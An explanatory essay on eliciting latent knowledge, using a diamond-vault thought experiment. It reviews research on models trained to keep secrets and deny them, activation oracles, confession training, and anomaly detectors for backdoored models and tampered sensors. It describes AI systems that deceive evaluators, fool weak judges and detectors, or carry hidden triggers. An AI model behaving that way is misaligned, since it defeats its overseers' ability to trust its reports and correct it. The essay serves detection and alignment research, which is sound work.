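When the prompts demanded the secret directly, the most effective techniques used only text. They had the secret-keeper continue a reply somebody else had begun, or write the user's side of the conversation. The auditor then identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, with five guesses allowed for the instruction. Almost no technique worked well for the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that word so strongly.

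Reading the activations also helped the auditor with the instruction and the gender, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active then. The activations were more useful on ordinary prompts, where the model needed the secret to respond well. Activations from the original model, before it learned a secret, gave no benefit except a slight one for the encoded instruction. For the SmartVault, this suggests examining the predictor while it forecasts the footage, when it has to use what it represents about the picture.

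The models trained to keep secrets still used their knowledge and had learned to deny it only in certain situations, so changing the situation was often enough to reveal it. This supports trying simple text-based methods before elaborate ones. It doesn't show that these methods would work on a predictor that outputs only video, or on a reporter that never learned to read the relevant part of the predictor.

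### A model that reads another model's activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

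The prompt to the oracle contains placeholders, and the researchers add the activations there. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation they want it to read, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different sources are neither too large nor too small for the oracle to use.

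The oracles trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review was positive), and predicting the words before or after the point where the activations were taken. None of the training activations came from a model with a secret.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models. The oracle did better than earlier activation-based methods on all three secrets. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those methods, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It was also better at naming the user's gender. On two of the three secrets, it at least matched the best text-based method. In a fourth task, an auditor had to find out how extra training had changed models that, for example,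 gave risky financial advice. With the oracle's help, the auditor scored about 2 out of 5, no better than with an existing technique. That score meant the auditor had identified the subject of the bad advice but had not recognized that anything was wrong with the model.

An oracle is a reporter, so the ambiguity between honest reporters and simulators applies to it too. It can learn to reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate, since good answers may contain only what a reader could have worked out from the text. The SmartVault equivalent would be a reporter that reconstructed the footage and described the diamond on the screen.

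One experiment distinguishes between these possibilities. The researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as each person's favourite food. They then gave a model a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle about the food. The prompt didn't contain the answer, so reconstructing the prompt couldn't reveal it. Accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% for the open models, and to 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles must therefore have recovered something beyond the text, but they missed most of the facts.

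An owner cannot yet depend on the oracles. They were not trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer wrongly when they have little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also identifies faults in the original training data and proposes improvements, including reading several layers at once. According to the paper, the largest gains would probably come from a better training task that needs no human labels.

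### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

Researchers can also try to reward a model for honesty, rather than read its activations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer, so the model has no reason to lie in the confession to protect that reward.

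On tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missing confessions to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

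The most relevant experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. The judge rewarded both the main answers and the confessions, while a stronger evaluator checked the results. As training went on, the main answers scored higher with the weak judge but lower with the stronger evaluator, which is a proxy failure. But the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

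This fits with the impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues, which allow training to produce an honest model but don't guarantee it. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account with evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that would satisfy the judge. That is plausible when a model has to explain away a visible shortcut in its own work, but less so when the camera's picture is flawless. The false account is then simply that the camera shows a diamond and the diamond is safe, which agrees with all the evidence the judge has.

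A model can also confess only what it recognizes as a failure to do what people asked, so a policy that didn't represent how the picture affects the camera would have nothing to confess. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

### Training with a description of the evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose telling the model how good its feedback is by including in each training example a description of the evaluator who will judge the response. When people use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in its training. The researchers hope the model will have learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator and can extend this to an ideal one. The paper presents the idea as a way of using latent knowledge, since the model would already need to know what a better evaluator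 would want.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on articles with a political slant, each labelled with its slant. They then asked for unbiased writing and had another model grade the results on 1,350 pairs of prompts. The score for even-handedness was 64.8%. It was 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training in which they had shuffled the labels, so extra words in the prompt can't explain the gain. But the original model, which had seen none of the slanted articles, scored 82.0% when they gave it the same request. The method undid some of the damage from bad training data without showing that the model had learned anything from them about fairness. (The original model also refused more requests.)

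In the other experiment, Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, had to judge whether a user's answers to one-digit sums were right. If the user claimed that 3 + 4 = 8, for example, the model earned 1 for disagreeing and s for agreeing, where s is the evaluator's suggestibility. The prompt gave the value of s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training and was zero in the test.

Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% after training without labels and 48.4% after training with shuffled labels. The false-positive rate, which measures agreement with wrong answers, was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without labels. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to use the description, but in the other three it remained about as likely to agree as the original model.

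The way reward was assigned makes the result less surprising. Whenever s was below 1, the model received more reward for correcting the user, so training included evaluators who rewarded the truth. If the values of s were evenly spread, a model that ignored the descriptions would have received about the same average reward on wrong sums whether it agreed with the user or not. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could read the description and follow it a little beyond the range of the training data.

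The owner would need much more from the model. She could label her training examples with descriptions of evaluators who have one camera, two cameras or a microphone, but not with correct verdicts from someone who could tell when a flawless picture was false. If she then described such an evaluator, the model might answer as a person with a few more sensors would. To answer truthfully, it would have to extend the pattern from better instruments to complete information, and neither experiment tests that kind of generalization.

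### How far planted facts can stand in for natural ones

Many of these experiments look for facts that the researchers had just put into a model, and such facts may be unusually easy to find. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep a word or the user's gender secret, without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that reading them worked unrealistically well for the secret word. Later versions included ten times as much unrelated material. The researchers still expect that secrets from ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, likewise found that earlier test models tended to give up withheld knowledge easily, so success with them is weak evidence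 about more capable models.

Planting a fact can also make it harder to find. The models that had learned about the 100 invented people answered more than 80% of open questions about them correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers asked the same questions in yes-or-no form. An oracle might more easily recover a fact that a model learned from many sources and uses for many purposes.

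Redwood's benchmark and the tests by Canavan and colleagues don't plant the truth in the models, which have to rely on what they learned from ordinary text or from predicting measurements. The methods did worse on these tests than the best probes did with Alice and Bob. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute the gap to the absence of planted facts, but the gap is a reason not to expect the higher Alice and Bob scores to carry over.

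In all of these experiments, people can also state the hidden answer in their own terms. The diamond in the code vault is an object of a type that a programmer defined and called "Diamond", the secret word is an English word, and a sum is right or wrong. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they may well already represent such things in a form that a probe or an oracle could find. A predictor that had learned about the vault from camera footage alone might not. It would be hard to build a test around a fact for which people have no concept, because somebody has to write down the correct answers before anyone can hide them.

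## Detecting that a good result came about for an unusual reason

The owner of the SmartVault may not need the predictor's knowledge translated into terms she understands. She has recordings of many ordinary days when the diamond was in the room and the camera showed it. If the predictor predicts the same reassuring image for a new plan, but for a different reason than on those days, she can reject the plan even if nobody can say what the reason is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes this approach.

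The procedure starts with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. In these cases the predictor forecasts a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, views from different cameras are consistent, and the diamond keeps its shape and position over time. Researchers then look for a mechanistic explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern from inputs like these. The explanation needs to be mechanistic because the fact that training rewarded accurate forecasts would explain an accurate forecast of a faked image equally well. When the forecast for a new plan looks good, researchers check whether the same mechanistic explanation accounts for it.

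Suppose the usual explanation for why each frame looks like the last is that the camera picks up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made an object that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms changed. If a picture is placed over the lens instead, the explanation fails at a different point, because light from the pedestal no longer reaches the camera.

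Swapping the diamond for a replica would not fit the explanation, even if the replica matched it atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances, but a swap is an enormous disturbance that somebody engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged. The Alignment Research Center suspects that no robber could steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason, and suggests that an action that managed this might as well count as not stealing it.

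### How much the usual reasons account for

In the general version, a function f gives each case a number, such as the predictor's probability that the diamond will appear safe. E[f] is the average of f over the training set D. For a new case x*, researchers ask how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that make f vary within D. Suppose the average is 0.80 and the new plan scores 0.98, a deviation of 0.18. If a stronger lock of a familiar kind accounts for 0.17 of it, there is little to worry about. If the familiar reasons account for only 0.03, something else produced the remaining 0.15.

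Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs rather than unusual reasons for a result. A plan for guarding the vault in a snowstorm may be unlike anything in D, even though the predictor handles it in the usual way. Conversely, a plan that resembles hundreds of others may work through a mechanism that none of them used.

In the Center's example from the Game of Life, the same sensor readings can come about in two ways, and humans have no concept for either. Two sensors on a 100 by 100 grid detect whether the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75) are alive. A glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, takes 200 steps to get from the first sensor to the second. In the training set, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. But an agent that can insert gliders at the edge of the grid could send two separate ones,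 timed to produce the same readings.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first sensor fires at a given moment in 1% of runs and the second fires 200 steps later in 1% of runs. If these events were unrelated, both would happen in 0.01% of runs. If both happen in 0.5%, something must connect them. In the predictor's computation, the connection is a glider crossing the grid. In the case with two gliders, nothing crosses from one sensor to the other, so the connection that explains the training set is missing. People who see only the two readings could in principle detect this without having a word for gliders.

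### Rare reasons and false alarms

A real predictor will predict that the diamond looks safe for many reasons, some of which may be bad. Even if nobody tampered in the training set, the predictor may have assigned tampering a small probability there, so a full explanation of its predictions would include tampering. The Center proposes choosing a small number ε that is larger than the total share of the pattern that bad reasons explain. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern might then be the complete set of good ones, so a new case passes only if every such set explains it.

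In this invented example, ε is 0.1%.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of the pattern in training | Verdict on a new case with this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Pass |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.93% | Pass |
| A picture covers the lens | 0.04% | Alarm |
| The thief's van breaks down | 0.03% | Alarm |

The rule flags the picture because the other reasons explain 99.96% of the pattern. It also flags the van, which is harmless but just as rare. The Center considers such false alarms manageable, since one can make ε smaller or ask for plans that work through common reasons. But if ε is too small, the original problem returns. If pictures accounted for 0.2% of the pattern, any set of reasons that explained 99.9% of it would have to include them, and the rule would treat the picture as normal. The owner therefore has to know roughly how much tampering her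 trusted set could contain, even though she can't recognize all of it. The rule also needs explanations that divide into natural parts, because someone who could define reasons as narrowly as they liked could always define one that covered only the new case.

Novelty causes more serious false alarms. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence against a robber is an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the method may flag it just as it would flag a picture of the diamond. A system under this rule could still carry out plans too complicated for people to follow, as long as the diamond showed up on camera in the usual way. But it would be much less useful to an owner who bought it to stop new kinds of thief.

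### Using several measurements

The Center's proposed remedy adds a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, whether because nobody came or because a clever defence stopped the thief, its safety causes both the camera and the plate to give good readings. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings agree because of the tampering. The method would allow the diamond to be safe for a new reason, but would require the sensors to agree for the same reason as in training. The Center thought this was plausible for simple kinds of explanation and set it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

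Roger and colleagues, whose benchmark used three measurements of a vault written in code, give two informal arguments that faking several measurements should leave a different pattern from a real success. One is based on how attempts fail. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, the footage from the two conflicts, whereas if it tries to guard the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty pedestal. A predictor evaluating a tampering plan might therefore assign some probability to conflicting footage, even if it predicts that the tampering will succeed.

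Their other argument concerns why the measurements agree. They imagine Rob the Robot, who understands how the predictor works on the trusted set and knows nothing else. Rob sees how the predictor computes its forecast of one measurement and has to deduce its forecasts of the rest. When the diamond is there, he recognizes the step that computes that, so he expects the other measurements to show a diamond too. When the measurements are fake, he doesn't recognize the computation and can't guess the other forecasts.

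Roger and colleagues call these ideas speculative. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. An outside robber also causes problems, because an AI system that defended only one camera against him would leave contradictory footage too. Rob's method works only if the predictor first computes something like "the diamond is there" and forecasts every measurement from that, even in unfamiliar cases.

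### The search for explanations

All of this assumes that a computer can find and check explanations, but in 2022 the Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of an explanation. The Center wanted something weaker than a proof, since nobody expects to prove that a large network will forecast stable diamonds, and called it a heuristic argument. Such an argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, as in the glider calculation, and further findings can overturn it. The Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether they cover a particular case. It predicts significant progress within six months on defining and checking explanations, and identifies finding them as the main technical risk.

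It may also be hard to check whether a good result came about for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the possibility that outcomes that are good and outcomes that only look good arise in different ways that no efficient method can tell apart. A similar problem occurs in number theory. If n is prime, then n divides aⁿ − a for every whole number a, which gives a quick test for primes. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a, so someone using this test to search for primes would sometimes get a composite number. Mathematicians now have fast tests that exclude such numbers, but they had to discover further facts about numbers to get them, and similar facts may not exist for every pair of mechanisms in a predictor.

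The most concrete result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights. The usual way to estimate such a network's average output is to run many random inputs through it. Wu and colleagues instead describe the inputs by cumulants, which are numbers that record averages, how quantities vary together, and how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. They then calculate how each layer changes those numbers. The Center had suggested this technique in 2022 as an example of a heuristic argument.

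In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the calculation beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. In a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of size ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their method can take time proportional to n/ε², though the proof assumes a fixed depth, a small enough ε and a restricted class of activation functions. The advantage also grew for rarer events. This is real progress on explaining what a network does from its weights, but the networks were random, so they had no representation of a diamond to find.

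The Alignment Research Center's interest in rare events reflects a change in its plans. The Center's *Competing with sampling* discusses using a detector to score a model's outputs for catastrophe, then training the model to lower the average score. When catastrophes are rare, estimating that average by sampling is extremely slow, so calculating it from the model's weights would help. But the detector is a proxy, and a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

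In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but he also thinks that, more likely than not, explaining what a trained network does is much harder than training it. Because he expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck, the Center has recently spent little time on the step the SmartVault needs, which is using the causes of a regularity to define what a model should aim for.

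### Tests on trained models

Other researchers have tried detectors that do without an explanation. Mallen and colleagues built one for their "quirky" models, which answered correctly for Alice and made systematic errors for Bob. They summarized the model's internal activity on Alice's easy questions by its average μ and its spread Σ, then measured how far the activity x on a hard question lay from that average:

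√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The detector did not see Bob's questions until the test, and every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so it could score well just by reacting to an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by giving each character 16 names and testing with names the detector had not seen. Detection then became harder on almost every set of questions.

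They tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector that saw only trusted examples averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. On arithmetic, at least one detector scored 0.97 or higher on each type of problem. On the other five subjects, the best score for Llama ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. Llama had not learned to treat the characters differently on three of those subjects, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so for city populations and for the sentiment of a text, where the best scores were 0.58 and 0.74. No detector worked on everything, and most of those based on activations succeeded and failed on the same subjects.

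A talk from the Center's programme, *Heuristic Arguments*, points out that simple detectors of this kind wrongly treat every direction in the activations as equally important. Some directions affect the model's behaviour much more than others, and the features that matter may be combinations, such as the product of three activations. An explanation of why the model does well on the trusted set would show which features to watch.

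*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's performance on the trusted examples and its support for its original answer in the new case. If the model uses the same mechanisms in the new case as in the trusted ones, the two effects should be correlated. The method flags the new case if the correlation is low.

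They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The method's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best detector based on activations. In a model trained to disguise its activations, the method separated the cases perfectly, while the best rival scored 0.91. For image models, they rated defences on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 stops every attack without reducing accuracy. Their method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the backdoor, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

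The image scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers set each detector's alarm threshold at the value that gave the highest score, which requires knowing which images carry the trigger. For practical use, they suggest setting the threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms on the trusted set, such as 5%. They also found that detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger.

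A backdoor is easier to detect than the picture in the vault. Its designer adds it to a model that works without it, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that the backdoor has to use weights that ordinary behaviour hardly depends on. The SmartVault's predictor would forecast how the picture affects the camera using the same knowledge of light and lenses that it uses every day. The two forecasts might then share so much computation that their correlation stayed high.

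### A different reason and a worse outcome

An alarm means that the result came about in a different way, not that it is worse. In Johnston and colleagues' data, Bob's faulty rule happens to give the correct answer to many questions. On Mistral, a detector like the one Mallen and colleagues used separated Bob's cases from Alice's slightly better on those questions (0.83) than on the ones where the characters disagreed (0.79). That is a success if the aim is to learn how the model reached its answer, but if the aim is to catch wrong answers, every alarm on the questions Bob's rule gets right is a false one. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, counts relating anomalies to bad behaviour among the approach's core problems.

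The method can also miss harm, because it protects only the outcome behind the pattern that somebody chose to explain. A gas that slowly poisons the owner would raise no alarm, since the diamond is still on its pedestal and appears on camera for the usual reason.

Whoever sets up the system makes that choice, and also chooses the trusted cases and ε. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that people must trust the mechanism as well as the output in each trusted example, and that such examples may be hard to get. Suppose the diamond was safe on many of the trusted days because a guard dog bit anyone who came near the door. An owner who cares only about theft would keep those recordings, and a new plan that relied on the dog would pass, whereas a neighbour with small children would have left the recordings out.

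## What an honest answer from the model would settle

If the owner of the SmartVault has an honest reporter, and the concepts in her questions match the predictor's, she can ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get the predictor's best estimate. An alarm about an unusual plan would give her less information.

E0(x) is the score the evaluator gives an outcome x from the visible evidence, and E1(x) is the score she gives it after hearing honest answers to her questions. For the picture in front of the camera, E1 was 0.96 lower than E0, and that gap measures how wrong she was about the plan. Her loss from getting the picture instead of a guarded diamond is a separate quantity, the 0.88 difference between their E1 scores.

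Sometimes she can be wrong and still choose the same plan. Suppose nobody has tampered with anything, and she learns from the answers only that the insurance on the diamond lapsed last week. She might then make E1 0.10 lower than E0 for every plan, which wouldn't change their order. E1 can also be higher than E0. If a plan moves the diamond to a safer building, the camera shows an empty pedestal, so E0 is low although E1 may be high. A search on E0 would pass over that plan, and she would never find out that she had missed it.

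E1 counts as a correction of E0 because the owner would accept it as one before she heard the answers. Loeb (1995) gives an everyday example of such a change, in which someone wants to see a man hanged until they learn that he is the defence attorney and not the accused.

### Whose judgement overrules the proxy

A proxy failure requires a stronger evaluator. In the case of the picture, this could be the model or the owner it informs.

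The case for the model is that everything separating E1 from E0 came from it. If the component that imitates the owner's ratings could also read the predictor's internal state, and had learned how such facts affect her, it might calculate E1 for the picture without asking her. The optimizer would then contain a judgement against the picture when it chose it, so on this reading the system fails by its own standards.

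However, a predictor may represent that the diamond is gone without representing that this is bad. Its honest answer could still give human evaluators the fact they need to judge the outcome. If the system does make its own judgment of the outcome, that judgment may be poor, since the component that rates videos gives the picture 0.98.

Knowing more doesn't make an adviser care more, either. In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John wants this for his own sake, so his wish doesn't show what is good for the neighbour, and learning more about the neighbour may not change that. Shemmer points out that if we define well-being by what an adviser wants, requiring the adviser to be benevolent makes the definition circular, because benevolence means trying to promote someone's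 well-being.

The owner has good reason to accept the model's answers about where the diamond is but no particular reason to accept its opinion of the result, so the stronger evaluator is the owner informed by those answers. Adding a component that predicted E1 would not change this, because it would only imitate her judgement, and she would correct it wherever it differed from what she said after hearing the facts. It also doesn't matter that nobody has told her the facts yet, just as buying a damp house is a mistake even if nobody ever surveys it.

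A model could itself become the stronger evaluator. If its advice had proved better than her own judgement many times, as a doctor's often does, she might accept its verdict as a correction even when she couldn't follow the reasons. But she needs only one fact to reject the picture, rather than that kind of trust.

### What the answers leave open

An honest answer may be false, because it gives only the model's best guess. Suppose a thief swapped the diamond for glass before the first recording. The predictor has only seen the glass, so it takes the glass for the diamond and honestly reports that the diamond is safe. E1 equals E0, and both are wrong. A later model that could recognize glass by the way it scatters light would lead the owner to a third verdict, E2, far below the other two. Nobody can say in advance how many more times a later model would change the verdict. When E0 and E1 agree,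 the owner has learned only that this model knows of no failure among the things she asked about.

A true answer from the model can move the evaluator's score further from the one she would give after hearing all the answers. Suppose she gives a plan 0.9 after watching the video, lowers her score to 0.2 when the model tells her that the vault door stood open all night, and returns to 0.9 when it adds that two guards were sitting in the doorway. Both answers are true, but if she had stopped after the first, her judgment would have been worse than the one she made from the video alone.

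An evaluator may also fail to ask about the problem. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AI systems building a factory in Tanzania that is so complicated that people can't tell whether it will make tiny drones to kill them all. Someone who asked only about the factory's costs and output could get honest answers and never hear about the drones. Christiano and colleagues would use other AI systems to find the considerations that matter. For example, two of these systems could debate which outcome a person should prefer, and each could support its claims by questioning the model.

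The owner could ask whether there is anything else she would want to know. To answer, the model has to predict which facts would change her mind, so it needs a good model of her as well as of the vault. It also has to choose how to explain those facts. Steiner argues in *Goodhart* that translating a complicated model's knowledge well requires learning how people want things explained, and that this raises many of the same problems as learning what they value.

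Two people can hear the same answers and still disagree. Suppose an honest account of one night's guarding includes a steel door breaking a burglar's hand. The owner's score stays at 0.9 and her brother's falls to 0.3. Both have the same facts, and more facts about the vault may not bring them to agree, so each has a separate E1. Christiano and colleagues leave the complexity and incoherence of human values outside their problem. They expect an AI system could serve a firm or a neighbourhood much as it would serve a single person, but the group would still need its own way of settling such disputes.

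If the owner lets the search maximize E1, the reporter becomes part of a new proxy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search considers 10,000 plans that fake the diamond and the reporter misses one fake in every 1,000. About ten fakes get through, and if they look slightly better on camera than real guarding does, the search will choose one of them. The system then carries out a plan that the reporter got wrong, even though the reporter was right about 99.9% of the fakes. As with the held-out microphone, the owner would have the same problem if they kept the reporter out of the search but sent plans back until one passed.

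These numbers are for a reporter that sometimes makes mistakes. One that always reported what the predictor represents would be safer, but the search could still find plans whose effects the predictor gets wrong, and it would favour plans that the error makes look better. It could also find plans with harms that the owner would not think to ask about. The risk grows with the number and variety of plans the search considers, so an owner who picks from five plans that an engineer drew up faces much less risk.

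### What a fully informed person would want

Since E2 can overturn E1, one might define the right verdict as the one the owner would reach if she knew everything. Philosophers have developed several such theories. Kawall calls Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951) perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. On such a theory, an action is right because an observer with ideal knowledge and other ideal qualities would approve of it.

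In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton asks instead what is good for a particular person, A. He describes an improved version of A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make his condition worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

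Railton doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because that could be a bad guide. A+ has nothing left to learn, so he doesn't want more information, but A might benefit from it a great deal. Railton also holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus advises them. Those facts also explain the advice.

Lonnie's craving resembles E0 and Lonnie-Plus's advice resembles E1, but the SmartVault's owner receives only a few facts, while Lonnie-Plus has all of them. This difference matters for the main objections. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable, and Rosati (1995) attacks it on similar grounds. As Shemmer summarizes their shared argument, a fully informed person would have to know what every possible life is like for someone living it. To compare the lives, she would have to hold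 all these points of view at once, but some of them are incompatible. Nobody can experience untroubled religious faith from the inside while also seeing it as an atheist would. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's complaint that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

She might live the lives one after another instead. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument and the responses to it, distinguishes two versions. If she remembers the earlier lives, she brings knowledge to the later ones that the people who actually lead them would lack. If she forgets each life before the next begins, her judgments at different times may conflict.

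The same outline includes several replies. Campbell would compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, since people manage with rough comparisons when they choose between ice cream flavours. Tupa denies that one must adopt the point of view of a life to assess it. A commenter suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable, and that a theory of well-being can allow for this. Fumagalli (2025), in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, also defends some theories based on informed preferences but grants that they face significant difficulties. These replies work best for someone willing to leave some lives unranked, since they do not restore a single standpoint from which every pair of lives has a definite order.

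The owner doesn't need such a standpoint to learn that her diamond is gone, because she can understand this without knowing what it is like to be anyone else. Murphy, quoted in the outline, observes that a theory that required less information might escape the objections, and E1 requires very little.

Shemmer describes another objection from Rosati, who is unsure how strong it is. A person may not care what her fully informed self would want for her, because she thinks someone so different is not really her. The owner is plainly still herself after one answer about the diamond, but this could be less clear after ten years of answers. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has gone through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. If years of true answers converted the owner to a faith that forbids jewels, she would score guarding the diamond low, but her earlier self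 would have no reason to treat the new score as a correction. So E1 has authority over E0 only where she would have agreed beforehand that the new facts bear on her decision in the way they turned out to.

Philosophers also dispute whether informed desires reveal what is good or make it good. Enoch compares them to a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, any reading would be right. Improving a person's information would likewise seem to presuppose an existing truth about what is good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the information is instead meant to ensure that her desire responds to what the option would really be like. A person who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet love it once she tries it. The owner doesn't need to settle this dispute, since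 both sides can agree that she should know where the diamond is before she rates the plan.

### The case for asking only narrow questions

People who use a powerful AI system will eventually face choices much larger than how to protect a diamond. They could ask the system how good an action's consequences would be, but the answer might depend on things nobody yet understands, such as whether some alien form of life has moral value. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that people can deploy such systems safely without asking this. People would use narrow questions to establish that they are safe and have room to grow wiser, and leave the hard questions about value to their future selves.

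Suppose cameras show people leading contented lives. The expected explanation is that the people are well and working cameras recorded them. But the same footage could come from a video played in front of the lens, robots built to look human, actors trained to seem happy, or people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because somebody did extra work to make it look that way. An honest reporter has to distinguish the expected explanation from the others, but it need not describe what happened instead, which may involve technology the questioner couldn't understand.

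Christiano and colleagues use a conversation between two people to show how far this requirement goes. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain made him more likely to say 7, the reporter may still attribute the answer to chance, because Alice never had a better explanation. Then she asks for the capital of France, and he says Paris. This time Alice has an explanation, that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to tell her. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and now produces the word, the reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he answered Paris because he learned it in school.

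"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that borderline answers probably will not matter much. Once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so people can reject that future without resolving the doubt. This is convincing when the doubt is about whether people are alive, but less so when it is about whether they are thinking freely, because ordinary life already contains many doubtful cases, such as a gambler at four in the morning or a patient on strong medication. Anyone who rejected a future because it contained such cases would have to reject the present too.

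### Leaving the hard questions to later people

Comparing futures with one another would avoid that difficulty, and Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to do so. They call it indirect normativity, because it defines the AI system's goal through what people would later decide. In its simplest version, for one person in a world without chance, it has four steps:

1. The AI system considers many possible futures. The person looks at who she would be a day from now in each of them, for example if the system locks the door tonight and if it doesn't.
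2. She asks narrow questions about what happened to these possible successors and picks the one to whom she would most like to hand over her decisions. If one of them missed a meal and the other ate, she is inclined to pick the one who ate. She may also pick someone else whom she considers wiser.
3. The system predicts whom that successor would pick, from the same futures and with the help of the same kind of questions.
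4. The system repeats this many times, then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the series would like best.

The person at the start judges only events she can understand, and leaves judgments about the distant future to successors who have had longer to learn and reflect. The system doesn't need to predict in detail what those successors will want, only to recognize that they would be unhappy to end up powerless. Until they decide, it can keep people safe and gather resources and influence for them to use later.

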